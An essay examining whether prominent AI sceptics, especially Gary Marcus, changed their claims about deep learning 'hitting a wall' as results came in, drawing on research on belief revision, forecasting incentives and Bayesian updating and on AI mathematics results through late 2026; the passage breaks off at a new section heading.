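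*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous story about a refuted belief, has held up less well than any of these experiments. In it, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted a catastrophic flood in December 1954 and promised her followers that a flying saucer would rescue them. They reported that members believed more firmly after the date passed and began looking for converts. The book helped establish the idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict, which they may relieve by explaining the conflict away.

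Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined the archives and reached the opposite conclusion. If he is right, Martin recanted despite having about as much to lose as anyone could, her group dissolved, and its efforts to win converts stopped. The researchers had also interfered with what they were studying. A forum discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, lists fabricated psychic messages among the violations and notes that Riecken, who had posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he "precipitated" the climactic events. In a passage quoted by Skeptophilia, Kelly points out that a later study of a Pentecostal group whose apocalypse failed to arrive did not reproduce the book's findings either. Not everyone agrees that his work overturns the older research, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, and other experiments support dissonance theory. But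 people who compare AI's critics to a doomsday cult whose belief grew stronger after the date had passed are relying on events that probably did not happen.

### Before and after taking a stand

An experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) comes closest to the situation of a public critic. In it, 325 people gave their opinions on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to justify their opinions to another person in a recorded conversation. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half marked the scale first.

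Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A flat statement that executions are barbaric scored 1. Someone who weighed the horror of certain crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and a higher score required explaining when each consideration should win. The average scores were:

| Whom the participant expected to face | Thoughts before taking a stand | Thoughts after taking a stand |
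|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Facing a stranger made people more thoughtful if they had not yet committed themselves and less thoughtful if they had. Before taking a stand, they seem to have looked for objections they might meet, and afterwards for reasons why they had been right. Taking a stand anonymously did not narrow people's thinking, so in this experiment the effect required both a commitment and an audience.

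Participants who thought before committing to a view also shifted their opinions towards the one they expected their listener to hold, while those who committed first hardly shifted. If the same holds outside the laboratory, an audience influences a writer's opinion most before the writer has announced it.

A less complex view may still be correct, though. The differences were also less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the people studied had held their public position for only a few minutes. The differences may be larger for someone who has held a public position for years. They may also be smaller, since a person who has spent years on a subject has already heard most of the objections.

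*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites studies in which accountability made people take contrary evidence more seriously and others in which it made them defensive. One study that found defensiveness, a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw on accountability and escalation, did not replicate when Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated it closely in 2021, according to the record for *Deescalation strategies*. Tetlock said in a 2017 interview with Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He thinks accountability helps when people answer to an audience they respect but whose opinions they do not know, and are under no pressure to justify what they said before. A newsletter writer with loyal readers and a well-known prediction faces nearly the opposite conditions.

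### What experts say when a forecast fails

Tetlock also spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, work he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them for probabilities, waited for the outcomes and then went back to those whose forecasts had failed. Their explanations fell into a few types. Some argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Others said that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it still would and only the timing was off. Some blamed the unpredictability of politics, or bad luck. A few said they had made the right mistake because, for example, overestimating the Soviet threat had been safer than underestimating it.

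Any of these explanations can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them so unevenly. Experts often said they had been nearly right when their forecasts failed, but seldom said they had been nearly wrong when their forecasts succeeded, although there should be close calls in both cases.

Before some of the outcomes were known, Tetlock also asked experts how likely certain events would be if their own view was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. He called these answers reputational bets, and they determine how much an expert should change their mind after each outcome. Experts who lost these bets changed their minds much less than their answers required. This is better evidence of stubbornness than an outsider's opinion that they should have been more impressed, because the experts set the standard themselves.

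Tetlock found that experts whom the media often consulted were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Fame may encourage overconfidence, but journalists may also prefer people who sound sure, and Tetlock's data cannot fully separate the two explanations. Experts who explained most things with one big idea also forecast worse than those who drew on many. But Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so fear of public embarrassment can't have been the only reason they made excuses for failed forecasts.

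### Reputation in economic models

Economists have shown that concern for reputation can distort even a fully rational expert's decisions. In the model presented in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996), a manager makes a series of investment decisions as new information comes in. Observers want to know how good the manager is at learning, but they can judge only by the decisions. A good learner gets accurate information and so acts on it boldly. A new manager who wants to look like a good learner therefore reacts more strongly than the information justifies.

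Later, the same concern makes the manager change too little, because observers would take a sharp change of course as a sign that the earlier information was poor, and so that the manager is less able. Prendergast and Stole did not apply their model to critics, but it would imply that a critic makes an overconfident first prediction and is then reluctant to revise it. A wish to seem competent would be enough to produce this, without any dishonesty about the subject. The same would apply to an AI executive who promised human-level machines early in a career.

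In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen model forecasters under two kinds of reward. Under one, forecasters want the market to think they are well informed, and the market compares each forecast with what happens. If the market takes forecasts at face value, a forecaster does best by moving their forecast towards the general expectation, because a forecast far from it suggests bad information. Once the market allows for this, forecasts are no longer biased in either direction, but they are vaguer than what the forecaster knows.

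In the other version, forecasters compete for a prize that goes only to whoever comes closest. Those who make the same forecast as everyone else have to share the prize if they are right, so forecasters have an incentive to move away from the crowd. Public debate about AI resembles this contest when one person becomes known for correctly predicting a crash or a breakthrough that nobody else expected, and it rewards extreme optimists as much as extreme pessimists. These theorems about idealised forecasters show that such incentives could distort forecasts, but we would still need to measure whether they do.

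### When it pays to hold firm

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. Suppose a critic has made a prediction and unfavorable evidence has appeared. A critic who concedes now will lose 3 units of reputation. One who holds firm will lose 6 if events later refute the prediction and gain 10 if they vindicate it.

Let p be the probability that the prediction turns out to be right. On average, holding firm brings

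10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

Conceding brings −3, so holding firm is better when 16p − 6 is greater than −3, or when p is above 3/16 (about 19 percent). A critic who privately gives the prediction a 30 percent chance would still do better by defending it, even though they think it is probably wrong.

In reality refutation is seldom clean, since "wall" has several meanings and a critic can usually find one that has survived. Suppose that this softens the cost of being refuted from 6 to 3. Holding firm now brings

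10p − 3(1 − p) = 13p − 3

The expected payoff from holding firm is greater than −3, the payoff from conceding, for any p above zero. The critic loses no more by being wrong later than by conceding today and might still be vindicated, so holding firm is the better choice even if the prediction has only a one percent chance of being right.

In general, if conceding costs C, refutation costs R and vindication earns V, the critic does better by holding firm when p is above (R − C)/(V + R), and changing one number at a time gives a sense of what matters:

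| Change to the first example | Holding firm pays above |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Refutation is never clean and costs 3 | 0% |
| Mockery raises the cost of conceding to 5 | 6% |
| Vindication earns 20 instead of 10 | 12% |
| Conceding costs nothing | 38% |
| A clear, dated test raises the cost of refutation to 12 | 41% |

Ridicule like that of 2022 can make it harder for critics to concede and more rewarding for them to be vindicated. Clear tests and a friendly reception for concessions have the opposite effect.

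The example leaves out that critics can concede part of a claim, that many people would feel bad about defending something they no longer believed, and that a reputation for candour has its own value. The calculation shows that the rewards can favour saying one thing while believing another, but it doesn't show that any critic weighs the rewards this way.

### How far a surprise should move a belief

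A critic who barely changes their mind after one surprising result may be reasoning correctly. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing beliefs, you multiply the initial odds that a claim is true by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a critic is 90 percent confident in a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1. Then a result appears that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, so the critic should now be 75 percent confident. The evidence supports this change, though an impatient opponent might see it as refusing to face the facts because the critic still thinks the claim is probably true.

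After a second surprising result of the same strength, the odds would be 9 to 9, and the critic's confidence should be 50 percent. After a third, the odds would be 9 to 27 and confidence should be 25 percent, so the critic should think the claim is probably false.

The three results have to be independent, so that each is still informative once you know the others. Three impressive scores from the same new model may all reflect one improvement, or one leak of test questions into the training data, and should count for little more than a single score. It also matters whether each result helps or hurts the critic's case. If a striking failure, with a ratio of 3 to 1 in the critic's favour, came between two successes, the critic would finish at 75 percent.

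Much of the disagreement between critics and their opponents is probably about the ratio. A critic might think that a result was only 1.2 times as likely if the claim was false as if it was true, perhaps because the developer chose which results to publish. Three such results would lower 90 percent confidence to 84 percent, which an outsider could hardly distinguish from no change. Ten would lower it to 59 percent, so small doubts about each result do not justify never changing one's confidence.

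### Signs of a stake

Good reasoning and concern for reputation often lead a critic to do the same thing, such as wait for more evidence. The cases worth examining are the few in which they would lead to different choices.

Evidence is useful when we can compare a result with how likely it seemed beforehand, and someone who changes the test after seeing the result gives up that comparison. But the change helps protect their reputation, because it makes a failed prediction look undecided. Replacing a test can be justified, for instance if the questions have leaked, but a candid critic would say whether the old test had been met before proposing a new one. A critic who never mentions the old test again has shifted the goalposts.

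It is hard to prove that a critic holds unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard, but probability theory provides a check. Suppose that language models would fail a certain kind of puzzle 80 percent of the time if a critic's claim was true, and 40 percent of the time if it was false. A failure then supports the claim by 2 to 1. A success would occur 20 percent of the time if the claim was true and 60 percent if it was false, so it counts against the claim by 3 to 1. Anyone who publicises the failures as evidence has to accept the successes as evidence too. A critic who says that success on these puzzles proves nothing, because models can memorise the answers, may well be right, but then failure is also weaker evidence for the general claim than it seemed. An outsider can look for matched cases, like those in the death-penalty experiment, and check whether the critic accepted the same test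 when the result went the other way.

**Forecasters may also drop the deadline from a forecast.** "Within five years" becomes "eventually", which nothing can refute. The passing of time should itself have changed the forecaster's mind. If somebody was 90 percent sure that an event would happen within five years and thought each year equally likely, then after four years without it, the chance that it will happen in the fifth is down to 64 percent. A forecaster can reasonably extend a deadline, since plenty of good forecasts have set the date too early, but should also lower the confidence and admit that the first date was wrong.

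The last sign is that the critic's **confidence doesn't change after repeated surprises**. Someone whose confidence never changes is treating every result as equally likely whether the claim is true or false. That may be correct for a claim as broad as "scaling alone will never produce AGI". It is a problem when the critic called a particular achievement unlikely and, after it happened, said it had never been in question. Old writings can settle whether the critic did this, as Tetlock's reputational bets did. A longer record also helps, because someone who makes ten separate predictions with 90 percent confidence should expect about one to be wrong.

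Sincere conviction can produce some of these signs too, as it did in the students who graded the death-penalty studies, who had no subscribers to lose. The signs therefore show that someone reasoned badly, but linking the bad reasoning to a personal stake requires a comparison. One could check whether people who held the same opinion with the same confidence, but had no career or reputation resting on it, changed their minds sooner. One could also compare how a critic handles mistakes in a famous prediction with how the same critic handles mistakes on minor, forgotten points. If the critic readily corrects the minor points but never the famous one, reputation becomes a more plausible explanation, though the critic may also have better evidence for the famous claim.

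### Critics who drop out of the count

There is a statistical trap in asking whether critics change their minds. People who do so tend to stop being called critics.

Suppose 20 researchers publish sceptical predictions about deep learning in the same year. Over the next eight years, 12 of them decide that they were mostly wrong and go back to other work or start building language models. Journalists who need a sceptic call the other eight, who haven't changed their minds. A reader who lists the well-known critics will find only those eight and may conclude that critics never change their minds, even though 60 percent of the original 20 did.

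Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described a related effect in his essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. After a group suffers a setback, its moderate members leave first, and the average belief of those who remain becomes more extreme even if no individual has changed. A participant in the forum discussion of Kelly's paper pointed out that the essay relied on *When Prophecy Fails* and so needs a better example, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that case.

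Enthusiasts who lose faith in scaling may also become critics, which makes the group look more flexible than its original members were. Someone who abandons a technical prediction may remain a critic for other reasons, such as concern about safety or business practices.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing whom to study at the start, as medical researchers do when they follow everyone who began a treatment instead of only those who stayed on it. For AI, they might include everyone who published a sceptical forecast before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, even little-known critics. The most famous critics are much easier to study because they have left so many dated texts. But if Tetlock's finding about fame carries over, they are also likely to be more overconfident than sceptical researchers in general, and so a poor guide to how the others have behaved.

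## Did the critics change the claim after the results came in?

Marcus is the easiest of the critics to check because he has explained his 2022 essay to readers at least six times. Newer and better models had appeared before each explanation, so comparing the explanations shows whether his claim changed as the results came in.

### The essay and its retellings

| Date | What Marcus wrote |
|---|---|
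| March 2022 | Deep learning may already be near its scaling limits and will prove a tiny part of trustworthy AI; hybrids are the best way forward |
| March 2024 | He would raise the same concerns again |
| February 2025 | The key claim was that pure scaling of LLMs would not bring AGI |
| 9 May 2026 | The essay was about neither revenue nor AI's upper limits, and its substance was "100% correct" |
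| 26 May 2026 | Neurosymbolic AI is saving deep learning from hitting the wall |

Much of what Marcus (2026) wrote on 9 May is faithful to his original Nautilus essay. That essay didn't mention revenue, and it set no limit on AI as a whole, since he expected hybrids to take it further. He didn't add the emphasis on AGI later, either. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he recalled that he had attacked the idea of reaching AGI by scaling in the first essay of his newsletter, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

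But the claim about AGI is narrower than the one he made in March 2022. The abbreviation AGI appears once in that essay, in a remark about how much knowledge exists only in symbolic form. His forecast was about trustworthy AI, and his examples were radiology, driverless cars and chatbots that give dangerous advice. If a system became reliable enough to read scans while remaining far from AGI, that would count against the 2022 forecast but not against the later claim.

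Marcus's later accounts of his claim also leave out its timing. In 2022 he thought that scaling limits might "already" be in sight. GPT-4 came out a year later, and in February 2025 he called it a huge advance and an improvement across the board. He added that he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be. The essay's "may" and "perhaps" are consistent with that, but few people who read it at the time would have come away expecting a leap within a year. That same month, Marcus reprinted in Fortune what he called the essay's two central paragraphs, stopping just before the one containing "already". He did say that he had written the essay too soon, but the reason he gave was that "the world wasn't ready for what I had to say".

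It is less clear whether Marcus changed his claim about money. The essay warned that tens of billions of dollars invested in scaling for self-driving cars could come to nothing. In February 2025 Marcus listed price wars among AI companies as a consequence of his argument, but acknowledged that he had only spelled this out in 2023 and 2024. Seven weeks after he said that the essay was not about revenue, Ma reported Marcus's view that the race for computing power would hit a wall. People who think Marcus's wall is about profits have misremembered the essay, but they may be accurately recalling what he said elsewhere.

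His confidence in the essay grew between the two later versions. In February 2025 he said that he had failed to anticipate in it how well Deep Research might work, but that it was "bang on" in most other respects. By May 2026 he said its substance was entirely correct. In 2022 he had complained, correctly, that GPT-3 could not integrate information from basic web searches, and Deep Research works by searching the web. It's hard to see what happened between February 2025 and May 2026 that would have made the earlier concession unnecessary.

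On 26 May the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted a fable in which neighbours keep commiserating with an AI developer about the wall. Marcus (2026) replied that neurosymbolic AI was saving deep learning from hitting it, "exactly" as he had said. His 2022 title was "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but he was now claiming that deep learning would have hit the wall without help. Whether that is a fair reading depends on how much pure scaling had slowed and whether the help was neurosymbolic.

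### Fading gains from initial training

Marcus has good evidence for the narrower claim. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI released the following February as GPT-4.5, had improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought it might be no better than earlier models at programming. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most influential believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up initial training had levelled off. "Everyone is looking for the next thing," he said. Sutskever had a reason to hope that size would matter less, since he was by then running a company with much less money than OpenAI, but the OpenAI employees had no such reason.

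In the same month, the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, noted that scaling laws were not physical laws and compared them with Moore's law, as Marcus had in 2022. Marcus complained that nobody gave him credit, and he deserved some on this point.

None of these reports described a loss higher than the 2020 scaling law predicts, so they don't show that the law had failed. The employees were disappointed by how little the better model could do, which fits a wall where loss keeps falling but lower loss no longer brings the abilities people want. The Information also gave a more mundane explanation: companies were running short of good text, and text generated by older models was making the new one resemble them.

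OpenAI had already found that it could also scale the computing a model uses to answer a question. It used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The longer the model worked, the better it did on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that in his earlier work on poker, giving a program 20 seconds to compute each hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. This kind of scaling also has diminishing returns, since each further step in accuracy takes several times more computing.

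Marcus thinks the need for a new technique bears out his essay, and it does bear out the part about pure scaling. But o1 is a neural network, its developers adjusted its weights by the usual methods, and it reasons by predicting text. It seems odd to say that a method had hit a wall if its users solved the problem by applying more of the same method in a different place. Marcus's proposed remedy was symbols, and people disagree about whether o1 contains any.

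The strongest support for the narrow claim came in December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

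By a rough calculation, computing power explains little of the improvement by itself. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so those Claude models used at most about 300 times as much. According to the 2020 formula, that would lower the loss by about 25 percent. Either a modest drop in loss improves a model's abilities far more than the figure suggests, or better methods produced most of the improvement from a model that wrote that someone died after drinking juice to one that can do a day's programming. Kaplan's statement supports the second explanation, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

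Algorithmic progress includes anything that gets more ability out of the same computing power, so it is not evidence for symbolic methods in particular. It also does not prove that pure scaling would have failed. If a company can get the same improvement from a cleverer method at a tenth of the price, it will use that method, and nobody will find out what scaling alone would have achieved.

The headline of Marcus's Fortune article, that pure scaling "has failed to produce AGI", is therefore true but weak, because nothing else had produced AGI by February 2025 either. Some of his evidence was also irrelevant, such as the failure of Humane's wearable AI pin, which had many problems besides the size of its model. His best example was Grok 3. Elon Musk's company had given it 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, and it still made up an earthquake in Montana when Marcus tried it. This shows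 that fabrication persisted after one large increase in computing power, but without an error rate for Grok 2, we can't tell whether it had become less frequent.

### What counts as a hybrid

Marcus also claims that the field has quietly adopted the hybrids he called for. His main example is Claude Code. When a user asks for a change to a program, the language model writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the output to the model as text, which helps determine the next step. Marcus counts the code interpreter and the surrounding software, known as a harness, as the symbolic part of the hybrid. He takes a similar view of systems in which a model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies each step and either accepts the proof or reports where it fails.

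He was already using the word this loosely in 2022, before Claude Code succeeded, when he counted AlphaGo and AlphaFold2 as hybrids. He also argued then that symbols lend themselves to formal verification, which is what Lean does. A careful reader of the essay could have guessed that he would claim Lean as support for his view.

The technology entrepreneur Siqi Chen calls this a rebranding, and some of the labelling gives grounds for the charge. In February 2025 Marcus noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained its R1 model with a "rule-based reward system" for checking some answers, and added "Neurosymbolic for the win!" In this kind of training, a simple program rewards the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one. The program is no longer used once training ends, and people then use a neural network. A program also compared the 2012 image recogniser's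 answers with the correct labels. If checking answers with a rule makes a system a hybrid, then deep learning has been neurosymbolic from the start, and no pure version ever existed that could hit a wall.

Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, objects for a different reason. He says that networks using outside symbol systems carry out an old idea from connectionism, the school that explains thinking by networks of simple units. The idea goes back at least to 1986, when David Rumelhart and three colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, discussed how a person multiplies two large numbers. On their account, the brain's network handles one small step at a time, and the symbols are written on paper. A language model with a code interpreter seems to work in much the same way. But Marcus had argued since the 1990s that the mind itself manipulates symbols. On this reading, Claude Code is evidence for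 the connectionist view of what belongs inside the network, and evidence for Marcus against anyone who wanted no symbols anywhere.

By 2025 Marcus was also citing two leading reasoning models as support for his view, in a post called *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. This is in tension with his long-standing complaint that money went almost entirely to neural networks and left little for the alternatives. The journalist Karen Hao made a similar complaint about the narrowing of research. If he is right about the money, the hybrids he now cites came from laboratories that spent nearly everything on networks. His position could still be consistent, because interpreters and proof checkers already existed and cost little to attach. But then the network was the expensive part and the part that improved so much.

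To make a prediction out of "AI will need neurosymbolic methods", one has to decide what the word leaves out:

| A hybrid is any system in which... | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| programmed rules play some part in training or use | AlphaGo, R1, Claude Code | Almost nothing |
| the network uses outside symbolic tools as it works | Claude Code | A model answering alone |
| people programmed the main reasoning procedure | AlphaGo | R1, Claude Code |

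No result could refute the prediction under the first definition. The prediction has done badly under the last definition, because the network does the planning in the most capable systems of 2026. The middle definition is the most interesting because a developer can test it by switching off the tools and seeing what the network does without them.

OpenAI did roughly this in July 2025 with the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Its experimental model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without internet access or mathematical software. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American reported that only 26 of 630 contestants did better. A year earlier, such systems had struggled with elementary mathematics.

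The mathematics results of 2026 support the same conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said in August that its model had found the arguments for ten new results, at a total cost of about $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean afterwards, so Lean was used only to check these proofs. Lean may have had a larger role during training, which OpenAI has not described in detail. That would make the model a hybrid only under the definition that includes almost every system.

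One of Marcus's four reasons for wanting hybrids in 2022 was that deep learning alone kept struggling "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic", which was true of the networks of the time. That reason is much weaker once a network can win Olympiad medals unaided. Such a network doesn't rule out the more modest claim that tools make networks more reliable, which Claude Code supports and hardly anyone now disputes. Marcus does not think a hybrid is sufficient. In his interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared LLMs to fast, reflexive thought and classical AI to slow deliberation, and said that combining them "might get us part of the way there".

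### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics was still a weakness of language models in 2024, but in 2026 it became their greatest success. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results at once. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives the number as 706, while others give 377. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely one can estimate the number of primes below a given number.

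Hardly anyone expected this. Expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that at least one more of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. The critics' surprise therefore doesn't count against them, and they should be judged by how they responded.

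Marcus responded to each announcement within two days. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" before explaining why people were making too much of it. A physics graduate student had claimed to find a fatal flaw in the proof, and the journalist Jesse Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, says that Marcus "chimed in on her side" that week and helped to spread her claims. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof. Marcus's newsletter post of the following day does not suggest that the proof is wrong, although he wrote that Alpöge "appears" to have succeeded.

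He held the autumn's results to several standards, and some of them were older than others:

| Standard | Applied to | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Known method and failure rate | October results | May 2026, on the Erdős result |
| Value outside mathematics | Both | 2024, and again in February 2025 |
| No human guidance | Riemann proof | 2022, in passing |
| Elegance and new techniques | Riemann proof | None in the 2022 essay or in his articles of February 2025, May 2026 and October 2026 |
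| Effect on share prices | Riemann proof | May 2026, as a point about business value |

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that nobody outside the company knew the procedure, architecture, training or number of failures. He had made the same complaint about the Erdős result in May, writing in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* that "we have a numerator but not a denominator". This is an ordinary scientific demand. Solving 377 of 400 problems would mean that OpenAI's system nearly always works, while solving 377 of 40,000 would mean that it works about 1 percent of the time on problems that suit it.

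The missing number matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the model, but less to a claim about what neural networks can and cannot do, because even a rare success on an unsolved problem shows that the ability exists. It also has little bearing on the Riemann hypothesis, which was the problem people had most often named in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about advanced AI, pointed out that one could previously ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. Marcus did not repeat the objection in November.

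**Human guidance.** Marcus rightly corrected the many people on social media who thought that AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis alone. He wrote that Alpöge had guided the work over months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise reports that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Marcus's 2022 essay contains a faint precedent for this standard, in his remark that the GPT-3 articles published by newspapers always needed human editing.

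Alpöge divides the credit differently. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he brought the work to the right starting point by analogy with a simpler problem, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe", and that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in praising its product, but he also gave up a good share of the credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus's post does not mention these remarks.

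The guidance limits what the proof shows about machines working alone. But the October results involved far less guidance, so it can't be a general answer to the mathematics of 2026. Most of those results came from a single prompt, according to the summary of Quanta's coverage in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Marcus had asked how the machine produced the October results, then asked how much of the Riemann proof it had done. Both questions were reasonable when he asked them. But a reader who saw only the November post might conclude that AI needs a brilliant mathematician to prove anything new, which the October results had already disproved.

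Marcus called the proof "hardly elegant", citing a length of 250,000 pages, and said that as far as he had heard it had introduced no new techniques or concepts. The page count came from Alpöge, who then admitted that it was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

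The complaint about techniques is more serious, because mathematicians value a proof largely for what it teaches them. Tao had said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection. Alpöge described new ideas in the announcement, including one of Claude's that he thought would astonish other mathematicians. But his sketch made no sense to experts. One told Quanta that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. On 22 November it was fair to say that nobody had yet learned much from the proof.

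In May, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the full output of OpenAI's model, attributed its success on the Erdős conjecture to patience and a command of existing techniques. Most people had assumed that the conjecture was true, so few had looked hard for a counterexample. By October, human experts had worked through OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), a mathematician described the implications as "staggering".

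Elegance looks more like a new requirement than any of the other standards. Marcus had never said that a proof would have to be short or beautiful to count against his view of deep learning, and it is hard to see why it should. In 2022 he doubted that networks could reason reliably through complicated problems. A very long, ugly proof with every step correct is, if anything, stronger evidence against that doubt than a short one.

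Marcus noted that the proof had not moved Anthropic's stock much in after-hours trading, and quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem does not help anyone negotiate a contract. He had already published a similar argument about business in May, in an email from Cal Newport, a computer scientist who also writes sceptically about AI. Newport wrote that few markets are smaller than academic mathematics. He thought a more generally brilliant model would be solving problems that obviously made money for customers.

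Marcus's point about Anthropic's share price is sensible advice for an investor, but the price is a poor measure of what the proof means for AI. It reflects expected profits, and plenty of great discoveries have earned their discoverers nothing. Marcus was also looking at about two days of trading, over a weekend, after a market slump. If the 2022 essay had nothing to do with revenue, as he insisted in May, the share price can't help defend it.

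His most important objection is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Lean can check with near certainty whether a proof is correct, so a developer can generate unlimited practice material and reward a model only for correct proofs. No such checker exists for a diagnosis or a business plan. The Riemann proof also drew on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that took people years to write and would be of little use in biology or robotics.

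When Marcus applied this limit to the Riemann hypothesis, he was repeating an argument he had made long before the proof. He says that he predicted it in 2024, and in Fortune in February 2025 he argued that the new reasoning models did well in mathematics and programming because developers could produce large amounts of verified data in those fields. In a later post, which traeai reproduces, he wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success on such problems generalises to everything else. That is too strong, because the same families of models have also become more useful in other work. Newport made a similar argument in May, when he compared OpenAI to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight.

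Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, works less well. He is right that Lean and mathlib are special-purpose tools, but the system using them is not. Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude also writes software, and that spring Marcus had called a programming assistant built on Claude the biggest advance since LLMs.

In 2022 Marcus had also offered models' failures at arithmetic as evidence for his side, which neither of his autumn posts mentions. If mathematics is a special case when models succeed at it, it was presumably also a special case when they failed. Marcus has a partial answer, since a system that cannot manage an orderly subject is unlikely to manage a messy one, while a system that masters the orderly subject may still fail at the messy one. The failures could therefore reasonably count for more than the successes, but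 if the failures are evidence, the successes must be too.

Yudkowsky draws the boundary in almost the same place as Marcus but finds it much less comforting. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he counts AI research as testable. Williams treats the question as open and thinks we might end up with machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence so far doesn't fully support either Marcus or Yudkowsky. New training methods are easy to score, yet in Epoch AI's test that October two leading models fell far short of a recent human invention, so a reliable checker was not enough.

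## Do the critics cite failures and leave out successes?

A language model that makes one mistake in every 1,000 answers will make 1,000 mistakes in a million answers. If its developers make it ten times more reliable, it will still make 100. Marcus averages ten posts a month, so 100 mistakes would be enough for him to cite a new one in every post for ten months. If people ask the better model 100 times as many questions, it will make 10,000 mistakes, ten times as many as the worse model did.

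A collection of failures shows that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs or whether it is becoming rarer. Collections of successes have the same weakness, as Marcus pointed out about OpenAI's mathematics results. To find out whether critics have been selective, we need to know what else they reported and what happened when someone retried their examples.

### The questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

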